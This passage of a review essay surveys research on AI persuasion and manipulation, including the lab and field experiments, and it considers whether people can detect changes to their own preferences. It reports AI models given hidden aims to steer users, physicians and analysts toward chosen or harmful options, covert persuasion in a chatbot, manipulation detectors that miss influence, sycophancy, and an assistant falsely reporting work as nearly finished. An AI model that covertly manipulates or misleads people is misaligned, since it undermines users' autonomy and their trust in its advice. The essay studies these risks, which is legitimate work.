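| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

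The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, the AI systems' lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over ordinary online workers. The best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

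Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

### More information in less time

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers made the AI systems roughly match the debaters' reply length and timing, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

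Slowing the AI systems down also cut their checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slowed systems much lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much they taught. Ratings for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell only about half as much. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

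This is good evidence that speed and length gave the AI systems their lead, but weaker evidence that the number of claims did. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and they had instructed the AI systems to persuade people with information. Coached debaters were also just as persuasive as the slowed-down AI systems, though they made roughly five claims per conversation, well under half as many. Coaching had raised their number of claims by about half without making them detectably more persuasive.

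Even if information accounts for most of the persuasion, the persuasion may not be rational, because participants didn't inspect the claims very well. Those whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Anyone would struggle to check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so people can be free to reject each reason they are given and still have no practical way to tell which ones to reject.

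### Donations, and what was left months later

The fourth experiment measured an action: after a conversation about Save the Children, 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI system, and those who donated gave more. However, the stakes were low, and giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easier than making a major decision such as changing jobs.

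Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their attitudes again five to ten months after the conversation. Among those who did, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

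A lasting effect of 1.9 points from a single 14-minute conversation is still notable. People who use an assistant every day might have many such conversations. These experiments didn't test repeated persuasion on one subject, so they can't show whether the effects would add up.

### Policy, finance and health

In Google DeepMind experiments covering more topics and countries, Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, participants discussed a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

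The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the risky fund. In one version they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The comparison group read cards that also argued for one side, so the results measure the effect of a conversation with the model relative to one-sided reading, not its total effect.

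The researchers counted participants as "switched" if they started on the side opposite the model's and crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted participants as "hardened" if they started neutral or on the model's side and moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. They also offered everyone two actions, one of which cost money.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
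|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
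| Health: hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects on investment choices. On health choices, it did little better than the cards, and the version given only a goal hardened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made it cautious on the topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

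Actions changed less than opinions. The differences in policy donations, requests for advice and paid health trials were too small to distinguish from chance. Investing clearly increased, but the increase is hard to interpret. Participants invested the bonus in whatever strategy they had settled on, so the increase could include people who had ignored the model's advice but felt more confident after the discussion.

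Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments, although their existing opinions hardened less. An average for one country, or for opinions alone, may therefore not predict well what people elsewhere will do.

### Why manipulative tactics didn't predict success

The researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the two versions changed opinions about equally often.

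One explanation is that both versions argued for the same conclusion and had the same knowledge. If the arguments were mainly what persuaded people, as the comparison with debaters suggests, adding appeals to guilt would make little difference. Some tactics may also put people off. There tended to be less change in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it blamed a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

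These correlations don't show that guilt fails or that blaming a group works. The model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, so the guilt may not have caused the failure. The language model used to find cues agreed with human labels about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, and labeling errors like these can hide a real relationship.

In the health experiments, 55% of people switched when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it was given only a goal. The researchers didn't count cues in these experiments, so it isn't clear which tactics, if any, were responsible. But the policy results show that the nurse couldn't work out how far the assistant had moved her by counting the guilt trips in her chat log.

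### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject and participants discussed it with a partner who was trying to persuade them, which differs from ordinary use of an assistant. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks.

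In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It did this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The researchers had registered their main analyses before collecting any results.

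The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's answers by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. If answers follow a bell curve, the covert effect would move someone from the middle of the group to about 51st place out of 100, counting up from the bottom, and the overt effect would move them to about 64th. The share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and by 21 with the overt conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true change could easily be zero.

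The overt result is close to the results of the experiments on debaters and canvassers. It was about half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 13 for the AI systems in those experiments.

The eight weeks had so little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics for conversation. By the end, 40% of the covert group still hadn't seen a mention.

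Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who heard the intended argument. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear the argument, its effect on those who did was about 0.034 / 0.51, or just under 0.07 standard deviations. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold difference, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

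Part of the rest is probably due to how little the chatbot said. The sentences that named basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and they appeared during discussions of other topics. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard over twice as many arguments as those who gave it few, but their views didn't change any more than the others' did.

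Timing may also explain part of the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks earlier, so the effect had had time to fade. The covert effect looked larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous 24 hours, though they may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted.

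### How many people would owe their view to the AI system?

These results can be put into the earlier formula for the share of people who owe a preference to a push. Suppose that half of a population would hold a view unaided, that everybody uses the persuasive chatbot, and that it turns nobody away from the view. If covert persuasion raises support by 1 point and an overt conversation raises it by 21, the shares are:

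- Covert persuasion: (0.51 − 0.50) / 0.51, or about 2%
- One overt conversation: (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.71, or about 30%

So someone who knew only that she held the view and had used the covert chatbot should think there was about a 2% chance (confidence interval 0% to 7%) that she would not have held it otherwise. After the overt conversation, the chance would be about 30% (25% to 33%). If the overt effect faded as much as the AI systems' effect did in the experiments on UK policy, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3, and the chance would fall to about 6%.

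A 2% chance gives one person little reason to re-examine her opinion, but Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size might influence a close election.

The overt conversation also raises Cohen's problem about Oxford and Harvard. The AI system argued against whatever each person already believed. It moved supporters of basic income away from the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. Someone whose mind it changed could therefore reason that it would have argued the opposite if she had started on the other side, so its choice of side was no evidence about basic income.

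That is a reason to check her new opinion, but not necessarily to go back to her old one. She may never have heard a good case against her old opinion, and the AI system's arguments could be sound even though it would have argued the opposite to someone else. She can now compare two sets of arguments, so she may be able to judge better than when she knew only one.

### Why are these effects hard to find in the world?

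Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI has not had the effect on elections that we might expect if AI systems out-persuade champion debaters. He says their success in experiments has not carried over to the real world, and his subtitle gives the reason: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, adding "but (probably) not in the world" and stressing how hard it is to know how persuasive current systems are. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be difficult.

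The field experiment supports them on the main point. People rarely give a chatbot the chance to change their politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterms, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with its assistant Claude were about elections or voting. The people who do raise politics are probably those most interested in it, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

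A company that wanted more influence could have its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even the restrained version in the experiment made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the eight weeks, though the researchers were paying them to.

Still, a lack of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none. A shift of a percentage point or two in public opinion would be very hard to detect without a comparison group, and there usually isn't one outside an experiment. The AI Security Institute lists reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content in many languages, but points out that these cases don't show how well the methods work.

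The field experiment could also have underestimated what a determined company might achieve. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand, and knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. On the other hand, the researchers paid people to keep chatting, added features to create more openings for persuasion, and chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views. Covert persuasion about abortion or immigration would probably have had even less effect.

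The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The laboratory experiments estimate the effect of discussing a subject with a persuasive AI system for 15 minutes, while the field experiment estimates the effect when an AI system discusses the subject only if it comes up. Which is the better guide depends on how often people have conversations like those in the laboratory.

### Policy opinions and personal preferences

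People can change their minds about basic income without changing what they want for themselves, for example because they learned something about its cost. The DeepMind experiments on finance and health come closer to personal choices, but the funds and supplements were fictitious, so participants had no experience with them or settled preferences about them. In finance, the researchers asked participants to divide money to make the most profit, and how to do that is largely a question of fact. The finding on AI companionship that Gausen reported is one of the few results about what people want from their own lives.

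AI may affect personal preferences more than the covert chatbot affected political views. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had to wait for an opening, whereas the nurse brings up her job every evening and wants to discuss it at length. In that respect, her conversations are more like the overt political ones, except that she has had hundreds of conversations and the assistant may not be arguing for anything in particular.

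There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on the nurse. Most people have never lived with a universal basic income, but she has worked on her ward for nine years and goes back to it after every conversation. If the assistant tells her that her colleagues don't value her, she can check that against how they treat her the next day. She could also lose her salary and pension if she leaves nursing, a risk people don't face when they change an opinion in a survey.

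No experiment described here measured an effect on a decision like the nurse's. The closest hint comes from the DeepMind results, where people's actions changed less than their opinions. Conversations with the model told to manipulate raised the share of people who switched sides on a policy from 31% to 49%, but raised the share who gave money to a campaign only from 12% to 15%. If personal decisions work the same way, an assistant could make many nurses want to leave but cause few of them to resign.

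## Can people tell when their preferences have been changed?

The nurse has only her own explanation of why she now wants to leave, and no comparison group to check it against. Psychologists have had evidence since the 1970s that such explanations can be wrong even when the person giving them has no doubts.

### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their choices. In one study they describe, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

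Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing the actual cause. A finer knit, for example, is a more plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings than the pair's position on the table. People's explanations can still often be right, because the real cause is often plausible. The nurse will probably say that night shifts have worn her out, because tiredness is a plausible reason to leave nursing. She would say this even if the conversations had done more to change her mind.

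Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never made clear which mental processes they meant, and that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of one study found that people did have some access to their reasons. The sweeping claim is therefore doubtful, but the nurse has a problem even if people only sometimes give a wrong explanation with full confidence.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

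The stockings study showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but it couldn't identify which shoppers were influenced, because some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gave a false reason.

Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of pictures of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some rounds, the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the picture that the participant had rejected.

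Participants spotted only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Even with unlimited time to choose and very different faces, they spotted no more than 27%. The overall figure rises to at most 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People with unlimited time spotted more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones.

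People explained these supposed choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a woman's smile while holding a picture of a different, solemn woman. So at least some people still had a trace of their original preference, although they hadn't noticed the swap.

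Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were too polite to say so. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls the effect "choice blindness" and presents it as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's research, which many people cited but nobody was continuing.

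### Would people notice if the preference mattered?

A mistaken explanation is more worrying if the preference itself also changes, as it did in later work by the same group. People who saw the same pairs again were more likely to choose a face that the experimenter had wrongly told them they preferred. In a 2018 experiment, Strandberg and colleagues secretly switched some of people's answers to a political survey to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions again a week later, their views had still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people asked to argue for the altered answer.

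One objection is that these effects are strongest where preferences are weak. Choosing the more attractive of two strangers' faces has no consequences, and people may have forgotten their choice by the time they explain it. The nurse would certainly notice if someone handed her a contract for a job she had turned down. When the researchers swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just tasted or smelled, people caught up to a third of the swaps, and up to half when the flavours were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. With political views, they caught about half. The procedures differed too much to compare these rates directly, but the pattern fits the objection.

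The objection is less reassuring when preferences change slowly. In Strandberg's experiment, people who were more involved in politics were no better at catching the altered answers. Over a year of conversations, there may never be a mismatch for the nurse to catch, because what she wants each night is nearly the same as what she wanted the night before. Her wish to leave probably also began as a passing thought after a bad shift. It may then have been as weak as a preference between two faces, and her settled love of nursing wouldn't have helped her notice who was encouraging it.

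### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether people notice when an AI adviser is working against them. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral adviser tried to help. A second had the hidden aim of steering users towards bad options. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user ended up favouring a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three had access to the participant's personality traits.

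Each participant considered three situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a quarrel with a close friend). Each situation had one good option and three bad ones. A bad option might be a fitness tracker that didn't exist or needed an expensive subscription, or blaming oneself for everything in the quarrel. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

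| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Financial: mentioned a possible hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
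| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned a possible hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The ratings moved in the same direction. The groups' ratings were similar beforehand, but afterwards people with a hidden-aim adviser rated the option it promoted 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower. The abstract puts harmful switches with the neutral financial adviser at 35.8%, which is higher than the figure in the results section and would make the effect smaller but still large. *PNAS* published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), that version reports that the hidden-aim advisers raised the odds of preferring a bad option fivefold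 to eightfold.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. That is probably true, but the evidence is indirect. People can find an adviser helpful and still suspect it of trying to sell them something. The researchers also counted only participants who brought up hidden motives unprompted, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Each group had about 39 people, so 13.2% is only about five people.

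Weak preferences are a problem here too. The situations were hypothetical, the products had no brand names, and participants were choosing for an invented person, so they had little reason to resist advice about something like a fitness tracker.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* tested people with far more knowledge of the subject. In this 2026 experiment, 225 physicians made decisions about anonymised cases in neurocritical care, their own field, with help from an AI model. The researchers sometimes instructed the model to steer the physicians towards harmful choices without telling them. The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% with the honest version to 49% with the adversarial version, and experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial version, 141 reported nothing unusual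 about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

These were medical judgements rather than preferences, but that makes the result more worrying, because the physicians could check the advice against what they knew about treating such patients. Someone deciding whether she still wants to be a nurse has no such standard.

### Writing assistants that favour one opinion

An AI system can also influence people without advising them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant affected the opinions in people's posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023)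 reports that most participants didn't notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing with an assistant doesn't feel like persuasion because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with a little help.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were unaware of its bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. That is about as large as the effect of the openly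 persuasive conversation about basic income, though neither figure shows how long the change lasted.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that researchers warned people about the bias either before or after they wrote, but neither warning prevented the shift in attitudes. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments for the same position. The researchers' explanation is that people change their attitudes when they write the biased views themselves. This fits Strandberg's finding that false survey answers had more effect on people who had argued for them.

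Warning a writer that her AI assistant is biased might fail because she still doesn't know which of her thoughts she would have had without the assistant. If the warning comes after she has finished, she has already written a page of arguments in her own words.

The researchers gave these assistants their bias deliberately, but ordinary models have biases too. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with a very large number of realistic writing requests and found that the models took consistent positions on many political issues even when the request was neutral. Different models had very similar biases on most issues. If newer models are also this similar, someone who compares two assistants might find that they agree and wrongly conclude that neither is biased.

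### Analysts who felt the conclusion was theirs

The investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write a newspaper article in 2026. Requarth recounts in *Feels like thinking* (2026) that Druckenmiller said the message was his own and that he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions. Requarth doubts that people can always tell whether ideas are their own after working with AI, and cites a randomised trial with professional analysts.

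In the trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent and recommend whether to continue a fictional programme that advised farms. During the analysis, the experts made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the experts didn't know about the coin flip.

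They chose the agent's option 86% of the time and the other option 14% of the time. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, about 14 of every 86 matching choices would have been the same had the coin landed the other way, and the other 72 (84%) depended on the coin. The agent's positions on the four methods were also enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

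Afterwards, the experts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The experts' silence about the agent is weak evidence that they were unaware of its influence, since someone who has to justify a statistical method will normally describe its merits, whoever suggested it. The experts may also have gone along with the agent because both options were reasonable and the farms were fictional. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the experts' sense that the recommendation was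 their own gave little indication of it.

### Does software do better?

If people can't detect the influence themselves, software might find it in the transcript. Researchers have built detectors that look for manipulative language, such as flattery or appeals to fear and guilt. *Measuring Models' Manipulation* describes a test of such detectors by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. More than 1,000 people each chose a personal problem, such as loneliness, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support. They then discussed the problem with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. The researchers had instructed the model to serve the user's interests, someone else's, or no one's in particular.

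When the model served someone else's interests, the median change was only 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was about 22, so a minority of people changed their minds a great deal. A useful detector would pick out those people's conversations, but even the best detector's output had a correlation of only 0.137 with how much people's beliefs changed, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

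The detectors looked for tactics. People can recognise a guilt trip and ignore it, but a gentle suggestion that suits them may change their minds. Other experiments are consistent with this. In Google DeepMind's policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used far more manipulative cues but didn't change many more opinions. Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics didn't lead more people to switch to bad options, though more people mentioned a hidden motive in the financial conversations.

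General-purpose language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to estimate a person's final rating from the conversation and the original belief. Their estimates of the change correlated with the actual change at 0.362 to 0.436, which means they explained about 13% to 19% of the variation. Information about the person's background and personality didn't consistently help. The estimates may be accurate enough to identify a group of conversations worth checking, but the nurse couldn't rely on them to tell her whether she had changed. She would also need a record of what she believed at the start. A company could use the same estimates to train a more persuasive assistant.

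### What is a feeling of ownership worth?

The feeling that a preference is your own is good evidence that nobody has influenced it only if people have that feeling much less often when they have been influenced. No experiment described here compared how strongly people felt that a preference was their own with and without influence. The closest substitute is whether participants in Sabour and colleagues' study found their adviser helpful.

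Suppose someone is equally likely to have had the neutral financial adviser or the one with a hidden aim and no list of tactics. If she found it helpful, the chance that it had a hidden aim is

86.8 / (86.8 + 97.5) = 47%

So her good opinion of the adviser lowers the chance from 50% to 47%. For the emotional conversations, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%. Suspecting a hidden motive is stronger evidence, because nobody who had the neutral financial adviser mentioned one. A person who does suspect one should take the suspicion seriously, even though the numbers are small, but not suspecting one is very weak evidence either way.

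People can also feel influenced when they haven't been. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They found the AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than the human ones, and also more sycophantic, but average donations were about the same in all three groups. Some people may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled each other out, but the result is still a reason not to treat feeling convinced as proof of having changed.

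The nurse's feeling that the wish is hers still matters on Frankfurt's account, but it is weak evidence of where the wish came from. She would learn more about its origin from something she wrote before the conversations began, such as an old diary or a letter to her sister.

The nurse should be more careful with the assistant's summary of what she used to want. Many of Strandberg's participants accepted a false record of their political views and then argued for it. If an assistant wrongly tells her that she has been unhappy on the ward for years, she may accept that too and readily give reasons for her unhappiness.

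## How does relying on AI affect the sense of agency?

Suppose the nurse also lets the assistant write her messages to her manager, and asks it who was right whenever she quarrels with her sister. She now decides less for herself, but she may feel more in control because the messages are better and the quarrels end sooner. Her sense of agency could rise while her actual control falls. It could also fall while her control stays the same, for example if she wrongly suspects the assistant of steering her.

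### What people hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic.

One example is a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could lead him to believe that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort his beliefs. It could press him into saying that jobs matter more than wildlife when he doesn't think so, which would distort his value judgment. Or he could see the facts clearly and care about the forest, but be short of time and submit a comment the assistant wrote, which misstates his view. In that case only his action would be distorted.

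A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly assessed the risk of distortion. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, though that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

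| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of severe risk | The AI confirms a delusion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |
| Share of conversations at severe risk | 0.076% | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Share with signs of actual distortion | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |

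These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. The nurse's conversations are much more like those about relationships and lifestyle.

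Users usually asked for this kind of help. Some wanted a verdict on a partner ("am I wrong", "does he love me"), and the AI called the partner toxic or narcissistic. Others had it write whole romantic exchanges and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Neither asking for advice nor losing a skill is a distortion in itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS still gets where she wants to go.

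### Regret over messages, but not over beliefs

In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had written or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another 50 or so cases, users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships because of them. Most users in this second group still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

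Someone who sends a clumsy message to an ex soon gets an angry reply or finds that the ex has blocked her. But a false belief feels just like a true one to the person who holds it, so she may regret nothing until she discovers the error. Regret is therefore a poor way to detect distorted beliefs. It may be even worse for values, because a person whose values have changed will judge the change by her new ones.

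That is one reason not to read too much into the empty cell in the table. Sharma and colleagues could confirm a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Their method flagged some cases in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, so the December result doesn't show that they never happen.

Regret can also mislead in the other direction. If a message ends a relationship, its sender has a motive to decide that it never sounded like her. If the reply had been kind, she might have felt that the message expressed her perfectly.

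### Higher ratings, and a rise nobody can explain

Users rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and their ratings reflect what they thought at the time. They gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any kind of distortion, and to those in which they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, probably because those signs often included regret.

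Developers who train on approval ratings like these could reward the riskier behaviour. But people rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people will prefer. In 360 invented conversations that invited the AI to take over the user's judgment, picking the replies the model scored highest made little difference to how often the AI did so. This is less alarming than the raw ratings, but it also means that this part of training did little to discourage the behaviour.

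Risky conversations became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took several months, so the new models alone don't seem to explain it. People were also bringing up more personal subjects, but the risk rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI. Or better models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations became a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

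### Daily users who feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day say it gives them more control over their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. Participants kept video diaries and were interviewed for about two hours in their homes and offices. They most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay and the respect male colleagues now showed her. An American said it had helped her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired.

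These gains mattered more to them than the AI's mistakes. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

Participants also had worries. Travis caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and thought he was "getting dumb". Lila wasted hours having AI revise her emails because she assumed its version would be better than hers. Few people felt more able to influence governments or the job market.

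These findings are all self-reported. Beacock and colleagues recruited keen AI users, so the study would have missed people who tried AI, felt diminished by it and stopped. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers. The researchers say that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skills that people will need later.

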